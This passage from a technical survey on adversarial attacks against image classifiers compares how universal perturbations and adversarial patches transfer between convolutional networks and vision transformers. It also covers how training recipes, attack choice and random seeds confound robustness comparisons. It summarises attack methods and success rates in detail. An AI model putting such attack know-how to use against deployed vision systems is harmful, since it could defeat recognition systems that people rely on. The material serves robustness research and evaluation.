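The diagonal shows how often each pattern fools the network it was made for, which averages 84%. The rest of each row shows how well that pattern works on the other five networks. VGG-16's pattern changes 62% of their labels on average, and GoogLeNet's changes 43%. Each column shows how vulnerable one network is to patterns made for the others. The matrix isn't symmetric. VGG-16's pattern fools VGG-F on 63.4% of images, while VGG-F's fools VGG-16 on only 42.1%, so a single number can't describe transfer between the two.

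Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call these patterns "doubly universal" "to some extent", meaning that they work across both images and networks. The table supports this qualified claim. Every pattern changes at least 39% of the labels on every network, so the networks share some weakness. But all six are convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, and the highest transfer rates are between close relatives (VGG-16 and VGG-19, or the two small eight-layer networks, VGG-F and CaffeNet). The results don't cover transformers, and they can't show which positions in an image are weak, because each pattern covers the whole image.

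The same network also has many such patterns. When the researchers shuffled the training images and reran the program on GoogLeNet, they got patterns that worked but had little in common, with a normalised inner product of at most 0.1. Each row of the matrix therefore tests one of many patterns, and another might work better or worse on other networks.

### When attacks stay within a family

In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) built much larger matrices, using 18 ImageNet networks from seven convolutional families. They attacked each network on 1,000 validation images, excluding any it misclassified, and then tested the attacked images on the other 17 networks, which gives 306 ordered pairs.

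Attacks made on VGG networks transferred best, whichever attack method was used. Attacks made on most other networks transferred well only to networks in the same family. I-FGSM, an attack that takes several small steps along the sign of the gradient, had a transfer rate close to 100% between different depths of ResNet, DenseNet or VGG, but often a much lower rate to other families. Su and colleagues suggest that an attacker could identify a hidden network's family by checking which source networks produce attacks that work on it.

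Transfer results also depend on the attack method. FGSM, which takes a single step, transferred best when the attacker accepted any wrong answer. The C&W attack, which looks for the smallest change that works, succeeded almost every time on the source network but transferred worst. I-FGSM transferred better with fewer steps. An attack that fits its source network very closely can apparently lose what that network has in common with others.

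Two details limit what these heatmaps can show. The near-perfect rates within families come from attacks that could change every pixel by up to 0.3 of its full range, almost five times the cap of 16/255 that is common in later work. Changes that large damage the picture for any network. The networks also take images of different sizes, and Su and colleagues found that resizing an attacked image greatly weakened the attack. They instead cropped the image around its centre or added a white border, but cropping can remove part of an attack, so some of the low rates between families may come from the size mismatch.

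### Between convolutional networks and transformers

Transformers are a harder test because they process images so differently from convolutional networks. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, attacked seven ImageNet networks with whole-image perturbations capped at 0.062, or about 16/255. For each pair, they took 1,000 images that both networks classify correctly, tried three attacks and kept the highest transfer rate. Results for five of the networks are below. BiT-50 is a convolutional network closely related to ResNet-50 but pretrained on a larger dataset.

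| Attack made on | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | BiT-50 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | – | 89.1% | 40.8% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 90.9% | – | 40.0% | 43.7% | 40.8% |
| BiT-50 | 9.8% | 8.4% | – | 24.7% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8% | 18.8% | 55.3% | – | 86.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.9% | 22.1% | 54.1% | 89.4% | – |

(One passage in the paper reverses the roles of rows and columns, but the caption and the worked examples agree with the layout here.)

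Attacks transfer easily between the two transformers and between the two ResNets, but much less easily between a transformer and a ResNet. They transfer more often from transformer to ResNet than the other way. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) likewise found strong transfer between networks of similar structure, and better transfer from transformers to convolutional networks than in reverse. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) reports that perturbations rarely transferred in either direction. It used only PGD, a multi-step attack much like I-FGSM, which may explain why it found less transfer.

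In Mahmood and colleagues' data, model family only partly explains whether an attack transfers. Attacks made on BiT-50 fool the larger BiT-152 on only 24.9% of images. Between two versions of ViT-L/16 that differ in input size (224 and 512 pixels), attacks transfer on 64.5% of images in one direction and 43.4% in the other.

The transfer rate also depends heavily on the choice of attack. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples Supplemental Material* reports that, from ResNet-50 to BiT-50, PGD transfers on 22% of images, FGSM on 38%, and an iterative attack with momentum on 55%. A researcher who had run only PGD would have reported less than half the transfer rate of the momentum attack.

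### Newer benchmarks and older failures

In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) review more than 100 transfer attacks and test them under common conditions. They conclude that some published methods don't beat established baselines in a fair comparison. Their results also show how much a better attack can increase transfer from the same ResNet-50. All the attacks below use 1,000 images and a perturbation cap of 16/255.

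| Attack made on ResNet-50 | Success on ResNet-50 | On VGG-16 | On Swin | On ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 49.2% | 54.6% | 19.4% | 11.9% |
| I-FGSM (ten steps) | 99.6% | 36.5% | 15.7% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM (adds momentum) | 99.9% | 57.9% | 28.1% | 14.5% |
| VMI-FGSM (also uses gradients from nearby images) | 99.6% | 70.8% | 53.5% | 31.9% |
| GRA (a later gradient-based attack) | 97.5% | 84.6% | 70.9% | 46.3% |

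I-FGSM and GRA fool ResNet-50 almost equally often, but GRA succeeds six times as often on ViT. The networks are the same in every row, so the 7.5% was largely due to I-FGSM. VMI-FGSM's improvement fits Demontis and colleagues' third quantity, since using gradients from nearby images gives the attack a smoother loss surface to climb.

How well an attack transfers also depends on how the source network was trained. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 convolutional networks and transformers and found that attacks made on adversarially trained networks transfer better than those made on standard ones. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) argues that benchmarks have underestimated transfer attacks by making them only on undefended networks. Letting the attacker choose a defended source multiplied the expected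 loss of accuracy by 3.73 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and by 2.15 on ImageNet. The ImageNet increase was only 4.22 percentage points, so the attack remained fairly weak there. Still, many older transfer matrices probably understate how much networks have in common.

### Patches made on three networks and tried on 127

All of the attacks above change the whole image. The broadest evidence on patches comes from Pintor and colleagues, who made ten, including the two that PatchMap later used. They optimised each 50-pixel patch to make networks predict one target class, such as "plate" or "banana". They trained each patch jointly on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet for 5,000 passes over 20 images, while rotating it by up to 22.5 degrees and shifting it around the image.

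They then pasted the patches on 5,000 other images, again with random rotations and shifts, and tested 127 networks. They describe 15 in detail, in five groups of three. The table shows the average for each group.

| Group | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with patch | Points lost | Predicts target class | Target class in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to make the patches | 61.3% | 16.5% | 44.8 | 43.2% | 79.3% |
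| Standard training | 71.0% | 47.4% | 23.6 | 7.1% | 35.0% |
| Adversarial training | 60.0% | 45.5% | 14.5 | 0.4% | 4.1% |
| Extra augmentation | 67.3% | 43.9% | 23.4 | 5.0% | 24.8% |
| More training data | 79.5% | 66.9% | 12.6 | 4.7% | 31.5% |

The patches lower accuracy in every group, but outside the source group they rarely make a network predict the target class. MobileNet, for example, loses 19.6 points of accuracy but predicts the target class on only 1.7% of images. The adversarially trained networks lose 14.5 points on average and almost never predict the target class. Whether the patches "transfer" to these networks therefore depends on whether transfer means lowering accuracy or producing the target class.

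Lost accuracy is the weaker evidence, because any square of that size hides part of the picture. Pintor and colleagues found that randomly generated patches also lowered accuracy, and that a network's accuracy with a random patch was close to a linear function of its clean accuracy. With the optimised patches, accuracies scattered further from the line. The useful measure of transfer is the loss beyond what a random patch causes, which the "points lost" column doesn't show separately.

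The target-class columns are more specific, because there is no reason to expect a random square to make a network predict a plate. If the patch had no effect on the ranking of classes, the target would appear in the top ten about 1% of the time. It appears there on 35% of images for the standard group, which is good evidence that part of the patch's design carries over even when the target isn't the top prediction. For the adversarially trained group the figure is 4.1%, so little of the design seems to carry over.

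Some networks differ widely from their group's average. One network in the augmentation group falls from 56.6% accuracy on clean images to 19.1% with the patches, a far larger drop than for the other two. Its clean accuracy is almost the same as AlexNet's 56.2%, so it may well be an AlexNet variant, in which case the patches were partly made for it. The wider test of 127 networks showed the same general pattern. Adversarially trained networks did better against the patches than their clean accuracy would predict, though their advantage was smaller than against the small perturbations they were trained to resist.

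Pintor and colleagues describe the dataset as a fast, approximate first check and note that attacking the target network directly would be more accurate. A network that does well on it has resisted ten patches made for three older networks.

### A recipe that moved to transformers

*Vision Transformers* reports success rates from 40.04% to 99.97% for direct patch attacks on four transformers, including the 65.17% for DINOv3. The abstract and introduction present these results as the transfer of patches originally designed for convolutional networks, but only the method of making the patches was transferred. According to the method section, the researchers took a method developed for convolutional person detectors, changed its loss to suit a transformer classifier, and optimised a separate patch for each transformer.

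The four transformers have the same basic size and 16-pixel tiles. The researchers fine-tuned each one to tell pictures of people from other pictures, then optimised a patch to lower the score for "person".

| Transformer | Pretraining | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k, with labels | 99.4% | 59.6% | 40.04% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, with labels | 99.4% | 33.4% | 66.40% |
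| DINO | ImageNet, without labels | 95.8% | 0.02% | 99.97% |
| DINOv3 | successor to DINO | 94.2% | 32.8% | 65.17% |

Similar transformers, attacked with the same recipe, differ by 60 percentage points. Testing only DINO would have suggested that transformers have no defence against these patches, even though the first network was still right more than half the time. The amount of optimisation doesn't explain the gap, since the patches for the most and least vulnerable networks were optimised for almost the same number of steps (3,039 and 3,024).

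The rates are less reliable than the spread. The patches are 30–60% of the image size, and the pictures of people are cropped around the person, so a patch will often hide much of the information the network needs. The study did not test a random or blank patch for comparison, which it lists as future work. It also gives two clean accuracies for the DINOv3 network, 81.0% in one table and 94.2% in another, and the 65.17% depends on the second.

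The study does include a single example of transfer. A patch made for the first network lowered the second network's confidence that a picture contained a person from 99.35% to 30.28%. Both networks are transformers, and they differ mainly in pretraining.

### What a failed transfer leaves open

If an attack made on network A also fools network B, then at least one change to the image, within the attacker's limits, fools both networks, and they share a weakness at least to that extent. If the attack fails on B, the researcher has learned only that this change doesn't fool B, though many others might.

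Mahmood and colleagues found that attacks made on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16 on 23.8% of images. When they attacked ViT-B/16 directly, under the same cap, its accuracy fell from 80.3% to zero, so the low transfer rate was almost no evidence that the transformer was safe.

A transformer and a convolutional network can share weaknesses that attacks on either one alone usually miss. Mahmood and colleagues tested this with an attack that combines the gradients of both networks and weights the transformer's gradient by its attention map. They used the 512-pixel ViT-L/16 and BiT-152, between which single-source attacks had transferred on 26.3% of images in one direction and 13.5% in the other. In the supplemental material, the combined attack leaves the transformer with 13.3% accuracy and BiT-152 with 12.0%, so it must have fooled both on at least 74% of the images. (The main paper gives a somewhat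 higher average success rate for this pair than the supplement implies.)

Finding these changes took some care, because with equal weights on the two gradients, the attack reduced BiT-152's accuracy to almost zero but left the transformer's at 56.7%. A researcher who had stopped there might have concluded that the transformer was much harder to fool.

Failed transfers do matter when the attacker has no access to the target. Mahmood and colleagues built a defence that randomly picks either a transformer or a BiT network for each image. On CIFAR-10 it kept 57% accuracy against an attacker who had all the training data and trained a substitute network, 26.2 points better than a single network. The same kind of defence failed against the combined attack, which needs full access to both networks. Low transfer can protect a system whose weights are secret even if the system has the weakness, but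 this protection may shrink as transfer attacks improve.

A successful attack may still fail on most inputs, as when a pattern changes only 40% of labels. Researchers sometimes use transfer rates to measure how similar two networks are, but a low rate can't show this if a better attack would raise it sixfold.

### Appearance and location

In a patch attack, the patch's pattern and its location can transfer to other networks separately, and different experiments test each one.

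| Kept from the source network | Chosen afresh for the target | What success above the baseline would show |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Position, at random | The networks respond to the same pattern |
| Position | Pattern, optimised on the target | The networks are weak in the same place |
| Pattern and position | Nothing | The whole attack carries over |

Pintor and colleagues ran the first kind of experiment. They placed every patch at random, so their results concern the patch's pattern and can't show whether the 127 networks are vulnerable in any of the same positions. The patches in *Vision Transformers* were also placed at random.

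The third kind of experiment is the most tempting, because a researcher who already has a patch and a map of the positions where it does the most damage can run it straight away. A success would be informative, but a failure would be hard to interpret, because the target network might be unaffected by that pattern and still be very vulnerable to others at the same position. For example, a patch made for a ResNet might do nothing in the centre of an image given to a transformer, even though a new patch made for the transformer would succeed there most of the time.

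Even the second kind of experiment needs a baseline from the target network. Patches optimised for DeiT-Ti work at nearly every position, with a success rate of about 63% at the centre and 64% in the outermost ring. A researcher who took the central hot-spot from Gu and colleagues' ResNet-18 map and optimised new patches there for DeiT-Ti, without testing other positions, might wrongly conclude that the hot-spot had transferred.

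## Is the difference due to architecture, or to training and the choice of attack?

Attacking a second network directly avoids the problems of transfer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. A researcher might map the standard ResNet-50 and the official DeiT-S and find that only the ResNet is weak in the centre. But the two checkpoints also differ in how they were trained. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes both recipes. The usual ResNet-50 recipe lasts 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and uses no regularisation except weight decay. DeiT's lasts 300 epochs, updates the weights with a different optimiser, AdamW, and alters the training photographs heavily. RandAug distorts them at random, MixUp blends two of them, and CutMix pastes a piece of one onto another.

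CutMix matters most because it trains the network to recognise objects in pictures that contain a foreign patch. The ResNet's central weakness could come from its convolutions or from training without such pictures. Gu and colleagues dealt with this by training both families with DeiT's recipe, but many comparisons use whatever checkpoints are available.

The dispute over whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks shows how much training and the choice of attack can affect comparisons between architectures. Most of the dispute concerns faint perturbations of the whole image, so it reveals little about where a network is weak, but the same confounding can affect vulnerability maps.

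### The early case for transformers

In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) attacked public checkpoints. Under PGD with perturbations capped at 0.3/255, ResNet-50 misclassified 86.3% of the images, while ViT-B/16 misclassified 63.6% and MLP-Mixer 63.4%. They concluded that the two newer designs, especially ViT, were more robust.

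Their ViT-B/16 was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about ten times as many images as ResNet-50's training set. A ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet misclassified 68.3%, so the extra data explains little of that gap. The extra data seems to matter more for the larger ViT-L/16, whose error rate was 60.1% with it and 77.0% without it. ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 also differed in training recipe and size (about 86 million weights versus about 25 million). Benz and colleagues acknowledge that, with public models, ruling out every other factor is "nearly impossible".

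They also report that the order can reverse when the perturbation is very small, but this reversal comes from counting images that the networks got wrong before the attack. At a cap of 0.1/255, the ImageNet-only ViT-L/16 misclassified 44.9% of images and ResNet-50 misclassified 35.8%. Before the attack, the rates were 20.8% for the transformer and 7.0% for ResNet-50. If we count only images that each network originally classified correctly, and assume the attack never corrects a mistake, the success rates are about 30% and 31%. The larger gap at 0.3/255 remains after the same correction.

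To explain why convolutional networks did worse, Benz and colleagues trained a convolutional network, a transformer and a fully connected network, all small and of similar size, on two images, one with a vertical stripe and one with a horizontal stripe. The C&W attack needed a perturbation about half as large for the convolutional network as for the other two. It repeated a stripe across the whole image when attacking the convolutional network, but drew one stripe in the centre when attacking the fully connected network. A convolutional network can recognise a stripe anywhere in an image, which may give an attacker more places to add misleading evidence. The experiment controls for data and network size unusually well, but training on two images provides only weak evidence about networks trained on ImageNet.

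*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* compares ViTs and ResNets of various sizes, pretrained on about 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. On natural corruptions such as noise and blur, ViTs did worse than ResNets of similar size when pretrained on the smallest dataset, but better against most corruptions when pretrained on the largest. Making the ViTs bigger helped only when there was enough data.

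Under white-box attacks, however, transformers looked more robust than ResNets of equivalent size, even with the smallest dataset. Larger models tended to be more robust in both families, so comparing ViT-B with the much smaller ResNet-50 favours the transformer.

### What happened when researchers matched the training

Bai and colleagues trained two networks of similar size, ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, for 100 epochs each, to a clean accuracy of about 77%. They then attacked both with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. With perturbations capped at 0.001, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. At the more usual cap of 4/255, accuracy fell to zero for both, so the researchers compared adversarially trained versions instead.

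| Network | Activation function | Clean accuracy | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8% | 38.7% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4% | 44.0% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5% | 44.0% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

An activation function is the nonlinear function that a network applies to the output of each unit. ResNets normally use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and has a sharp corner at zero. Transformers normally use GELU, a smooth alternative. Switching ResNet-50 to GELU raised its accuracy under AutoAttack by nine percentage points and closed the gap with DeiT-S.

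Bai and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks can be as robust as transformers if they adopt transformers' training recipes. For these perturbations, that conclusion misdescribes their result. The change that helped was to the activation function, which is part of the architecture, and the changes to the training itself made things worse. Adversarial training of ResNet-50 collapsed with AdamW and became very unstable with the heavy augmentation. The experiment does show that a network can match DeiT-S without attention, which is important, but it doesn't show that training caused the original gap.

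The opposite swap gives better evidence of a training effect. Training DeiT-S with the ResNet recipe lowered its accuracy under 100-step PGD from 40.3% to 31.9%, about the same as the ordinary ResNet-50's 32.3%. The eight-point lead DeiT-S had when each network used its own recipe therefore disappeared when both used the ResNet recipe.

The patch results support the conclusion about training much more clearly. For these results, the researchers used ordinary training and an attack that pastes four textured patches over at most 10% of the image.

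| Network | Augmentation | Accuracy under patch attack |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | RandAug, MixUp and CutMix | 47.7% |
| ResNet-50 | None | 19.7% |
| ResNet-50 | MixUp | 31.5% |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50 | RandAug and CutMix | 52.4% |
| ResNet-50 | RandAug, MixUp and CutMix | 48.6% |

DeiT-S leads ResNet-50 by 28 points when each is trained with its default recipe, but ResNet-50 is slightly ahead when both use the same three augmentations, so the 28-point lead should not be credited to attention. CutMix alone closes the gap, as one would expect if training on images with pasted rectangles helps against pasted patches.

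This seems to conflict with Gu and colleagues' matched comparison, in which DeiT-S was more vulnerable than ResNet-50 to one adversarial square. The attacks probably explain the difference. The textured patches come from a predefined dictionary, whereas Gu and colleagues' attacker could set every pixel in a square by following the gradient, and so had more scope to exploit attention.

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, object to matching training recipes across architectures. To align the training, Bai and colleagues had cut DeiT from 300 epochs to 100 and removed some of its regularisation, which lowered its accuracy. Pinto and colleagues instead compared 13 networks pretrained on the same dataset, each with the standard recipe for its design. They tested accuracy on unusual photographs, how well confidence matched accuracy,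 and whether networks could detect unfamiliar or misclassified images. They found "no clear winner", but they ran no adversarial attacks.

Their results also show that whether a network is convolutional or a transformer can be a poor guide to its accuracy on difficult images. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, the convolutional ConvNeXt-B scored 52.6% and the Swin-B transformer 49.7%. ViT-B/16, a transformer of almost the same size as Swin-B, scored only 24.2%. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) argues that convolutional networks with a few redesigned elements can outperform transformers on data unlike their training set.

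Pinto and colleagues compared each network at its best, which is the comparison someone needs when choosing a network to deploy. Isolating what attention or convolution contributes requires using the same training recipe for both designs, even though it may suit one better than the other.

### How much does architecture matter under a fixed recipe?

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) improved a training recipe in steps and applied every step to both ConvNeXt-T (29 million weights) and ViT-S (22 million). Each row of the table adds a change to the row above and gives the accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

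| Adversarial training recipe | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 epochs from random weights, basic augmentation | 37.1% | 31.8% | 5.3 |
| Start from a network trained on clean images | 41.6% | 39.1% | 2.5 |
| Add heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 39.2% | 7.3 |
| Train for 300 epochs | 48.6% | 44.0% | 4.6 |

ConvNeXt-T is ahead in every row, but its lead varies between 2.5 and 7.3 points, even though within each row both networks are trained with the same recipe. Heavy augmentation helped ConvNeXt-T immediately, while ViT-S needed longer training to benefit. A matched comparison therefore measures the effect of architecture under one recipe, and the effect can differ under another. The recipe had a larger effect than the architecture, adding about 12 points to each network.

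Singh and colleagues also changed the stem, the first few layers of the network. In ViT-S, they replaced the single step that turns each tile into a token with four small convolutional layers whose filters overlap. Under the full recipe, the new stem raised ViT-S from 44.0% to 48.1%, almost level with the unmodified ConvNeXt-T. It added only 3% more weights. A similar change raised ConvNeXt-T by 0.9 points.

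The stem helped even more against attacks that weren't used in training. Under an ℓ2 attack, it raised ViT-S's accuracy from 37.5% to 50.4% and ConvNeXt-T's from 38.0% to 48.4%. The modified networks needed an extra round of ordinary training for their new stems, so the training recipes aren't perfectly matched, but the stem also helped both networks when adversarial training started from random weights. The stem's overlapping filters might also weaken the 16-pixel ripple in a ViT's vulnerability map by blurring the borders between tiles. Testing this would require patch attacks, but Singh and colleagues used whole-image perturbations.

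In *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 with the same optimiser, augmentation and number of epochs. Accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 28.0% to 45.8%, a spread of about 18 points. When an image counted as correct only if the network withstood every attack in a set that used three different norms, accuracy ranged from 8.8% to 33.5%, a spread of about 25 points.

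Which family does better depends on the test. Under AutoAttack, which uses the kind of perturbation seen in training, ResNet scored 45.4% and ViT 38.0%. On the stricter test, ViT scored 29.2% and ResNet 14.3%. Liu and colleagues conclude that transformers often generalise better to unfamiliar attacks, but CvT, which combines attention with convolutions, had the lowest score on the stricter test. The networks also ranged from 0.7 million to 56 million weights, so not all of the spread comes from the type of layer.

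*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) shows, with a much more uniform set of networks, that wiring alone can have a large effect. The networks come from NAS-Bench-201, a catalogue built for neural architecture search, the automated search for better network designs. They share an outer structure and differ only in a small repeated block. Each of the block's six connections can be one of two sizes of convolution, an average, a direct link or nothing. This gives 6,466 distinct networks, all trained with the same scheme.

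Of the 6,466 designs, 408 have exactly two 3 × 3 convolutions in the block and no 1 × 1 convolutions, so they have the same number of weights. Their average accuracy across a range of attacks on CIFAR-10 varied from 21% to 40%. In most of the 20 best networks, the convolutions come one after the other instead of side by side. These are small convolutional networks without adversarial training, so the 19-point range may not carry over to robust ImageNet models. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) provides results for the same designs after adversarial training, which took 107,000 GPU hours across three datasets.

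### How the attack can change the ranking

Two models with fixed weights can swap places in a robustness ranking when the attack changes, as DeiT-S and ResNet-50 did when Patch-Fool was allowed to alter more pixels. The type of perturbation also matters. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, Kim, Kim and Lee suspected that ordinary pixel attacks were biased against convolutional networks, because these attacks mostly add high-frequency noise and convolutional networks rely more on high-frequency detail than transformers do.

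They used the Fourier transform, which expresses an image as a sum of waves:

$$\mathcal{F}\{X\} = M \cdot e^{i\phi}$$

The magnitude *M* is the strength of each wave, and the phase φ determines where its peaks fall. One version of the attack changed the magnitudes, another changed the phases, and a third changed the pixels. To compare them fairly, Kim and colleagues plotted each success rate against the distortion of the finished image.

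Changing pixels worked best on ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, while changing phases worked best on ViT and Swin. When the distortion was large enough for high success rates, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets to pixel attacks but more vulnerable to phase and magnitude attacks. At very low distortion, these patterns did not hold. A researcher who used only one type of attack could have concluded that either family was more robust, depending on the attack.

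Training also affected this result, since essentially the same architecture had a different main weakness when it was trained differently. The standard DeiT-S in the study was trained partly to imitate a convolutional network, a method called distillation, and it was unusually vulnerable to pixel attacks, like the ResNets. A DeiT-S trained without distillation was more vulnerable to phase attacks, like the other transformers.

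Too few attack steps can also distort a comparison. In Bai and colleagues' results, DeiT-S led the ReLU ResNet-50 by 9.1 points under AutoAttack but by only 5.3 points under five-step PGD, a weaker attack that made the gap look smaller than it was.

*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* found that, among models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, ResNets were more robust than transformers to one-step FGSM but less robust to eight-step PGD. The paper attributes this to the ViT's first layer, which processes each tile with one large linear operation, so even a single gradient gives the attacker a pattern coordinated across a wide area. A ResNet's first gradient is apparently a poorer guide, and the attacker needs more steps to correct it. If so, the ResNets looked stronger under FGSM because its single gradient was less useful against them. This explanation fits the results,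 but the paper doesn't test it separately.

Gradients can also mislead an attacker on a transformer, because the gradient signal through the attention weights is weak, as Lovisotto and colleagues found. Running a gradient-free attack on both networks is a useful check. If it beats the gradient attack on only one of them, the gradient attack has probably overstated that network's robustness.

The architecture catalogue gives an extreme example of how the ranking of designs can depend on the attack. Jung and colleagues ran search algorithms to find the design most robust to FGSM at a cap of 1/255. The best algorithm found networks that averaged 69.1% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 69.2% for the best design in the catalogue. Under APGD, a stronger attack with many steps, the chosen networks kept 23.2% accuracy, while another design in the catalogue kept 54.0%.

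### How much do checkpoints and seeds vary?

Singh and colleagues list four adversarially trained ViT-S checkpoints from different groups, with accuracies under AutoAttack of 36.6%, 37.9%, 39.2% and 44.0%. That 7.4-point spread is larger than the 4.6-point gap between ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T under their own full recipe. Even within a single architecture, which checkpoint is more robust also depends on the attack. Of the two ConvNeXt-T checkpoints they list, their own is more accurate under the ℓ∞ attack used in training (48.6% against 44.4%) but less accurate under an ℓ2 attack (38.0% against 45.3%).

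Small differences may also depend on which test images are used. The same list appears to include Bai and colleagues' GELU ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, tested on 5,000 images instead of 50,000. The two models tied at 35.5% on the larger set, but DeiT-S leads by one point on the smaller one.

A different random seed produces a different trained network even when the architecture and training recipe stay the same, because the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training images. The comparisons above give one score per trained network, so they can't show how much of a difference comes from the seed.

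This is a particular problem for the best and worst results in a large set. Suppose the 408 equal-sized networks in the catalogue were equally robust and their scores varied only by chance, following a bell curve. The gap between the highest and lowest scores would then be about six standard deviations. If seed variation had a standard deviation of one point, the scores would span about six points. Producing the observed 19-point range would take a standard deviation of more than three points. Architecture probably accounts for much of the range, but the order among the top few networks could be largely luck.

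We also don't know how much vulnerability maps vary between training seeds. Between them, Gu and colleagues and Du and colleagues mapped six architectures, using one checkpoint of each, so their maps can't show whether retraining ResNet-18 with a different seed would move its hot-spot.

### Where the dispute stands

The controlled comparisons do not support a general ranking of the two families. Among the larger models that Singh and colleagues trained with the same long recipe and convolutional stems, ConvNeXt-B kept 56.1% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack and ViT-B kept 54.7%. Under ℓ2 attack, ViT-B did better, with 56.3% to ConvNeXt-B's 49.1%. Gu and colleagues' result is better evidence about patch attacks, and it suggests that full attention is a weakness when an attacker can optimise every pixel in a token-sized square.

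These matched studies date from 2021 to 2023, and newer work hasn't made a network's architecture family a better guide to its vulnerability. In the 2025 patch attacks on transformers described earlier, success rates differed widely even between two ViT-B/16 checkpoints. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of transformer reliability, still lists the conditions under which transformers fail among the field's unanswered questions.

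### Separating architecture from training

The simplest way to separate the effects of architecture and training is to train two architectures with each of two recipes. The following invented numbers give the central weakness of the four resulting networks, which is the attack success rate in the centre of the image minus the rate at the edge, in percentage points.

| | Convolutional network | Transformer | Architecture effect |
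|---|---|---|---|
| Basic recipe | 24 | 6 | 18 |
| Recipe with CutMix | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Training effect | 14 | 2 | |

A researcher who used default checkpoints would probably compare the convolutional network trained with the basic recipe (24) to the transformer trained with CutMix (4), and might attribute the whole 20-point difference to architecture. In the full table, the average effect of architecture is (18 + 6)/2 = 12 points and the average effect of training is (14 + 2)/2 = 8 points, which add up to the 20-point difference.

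The averages hide the fact that architecture matters three times as much under the basic recipe. The difference between the two architecture effects is called the interaction:

$$(24 - 6) - (10 - 4) = 12$$

An interaction of zero would mean that the choice of recipe didn't change the architecture effect. When the interaction is this large, the researcher should report 18 and 6 separately, because their average, 12, describes neither recipe.

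How much the training recipe changes a comparison between two architectures can depend on the attack. When Singh and colleagues switched from their basic recipe to their full one, ConvNeXt-T's lead over ViT-S under ℓ∞ attack changed by only 0.7 points. Under ℓ2 attack, the same switch turned a 6.6-point lead for ViT-S into a 0.5-point lead for ConvNeXt-T, a shift of 7.1 points.

An interaction is also harder to measure than a simple difference, because it combines the random variation of four networks. If seeds vary each score independently with a standard deviation of *s*, and the researcher trains *n* networks per cell, the standard deviation of the estimated interaction is

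$$\frac{2s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With *s* = 4 points and one network per cell, this is 8 points, so the invented interaction of 12 points could easily be due to chance. Using four seeds per cell would reduce the 8 points to 4, but would require training 16 networks.

Sometimes an architecture can't be trained with one of the recipes, as when Bai and colleagues' adversarial training of ResNet-50 collapsed with AdamW. The researcher then has to find two recipes that work for both architectures, and the result applies only to those recipes.

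## How far can one network, or several, support a general claim?

Even a well-matched comparison covers only the networks in it. How much this limits a conclusion depends on the claim, because one network is enough to settle only some questions.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| This attack fools this checkpoint | One successful attempt |
| This checkpoint's robust accuracy is at most some figure | One attack, run on a sample of images |
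| On this checkpoint, large patches do more damage than small ones | Both sizes tried on that checkpoint |
| It is false that no network has this weakness | One network that has it |
| It is false that every network has this weakness | One network that lacks it, tested with a strong attack |
| One architecture is more robust than another | Several checkpoints of each, with matched training and a range of attacks |
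| A hot-spot is a property of the images | The same images, attacked on networks that work differently |
| Most networks in a population have this weakness | A random sample of the population |
| A defence works on every network | A proof, or determined attacks on many defended networks |

### What one network can establish

One photograph misclassified with a patch applied is enough to prove that the patch can fool that checkpoint. This result is narrow, but it matters to everyone who uses the checkpoint, provided that they can check it. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask researchers to release the exact pretrained model they tested, report its accuracy without an attack, and describe the attack with all its settings. They also ask for a precise threat model that states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, they argue, a claim of robustness is often either impossible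 to refute or trivially easy to refute. For patches, the threat model should specify the patch's size, whether it may cover the object, and whether the attacker can try many positions on the target.

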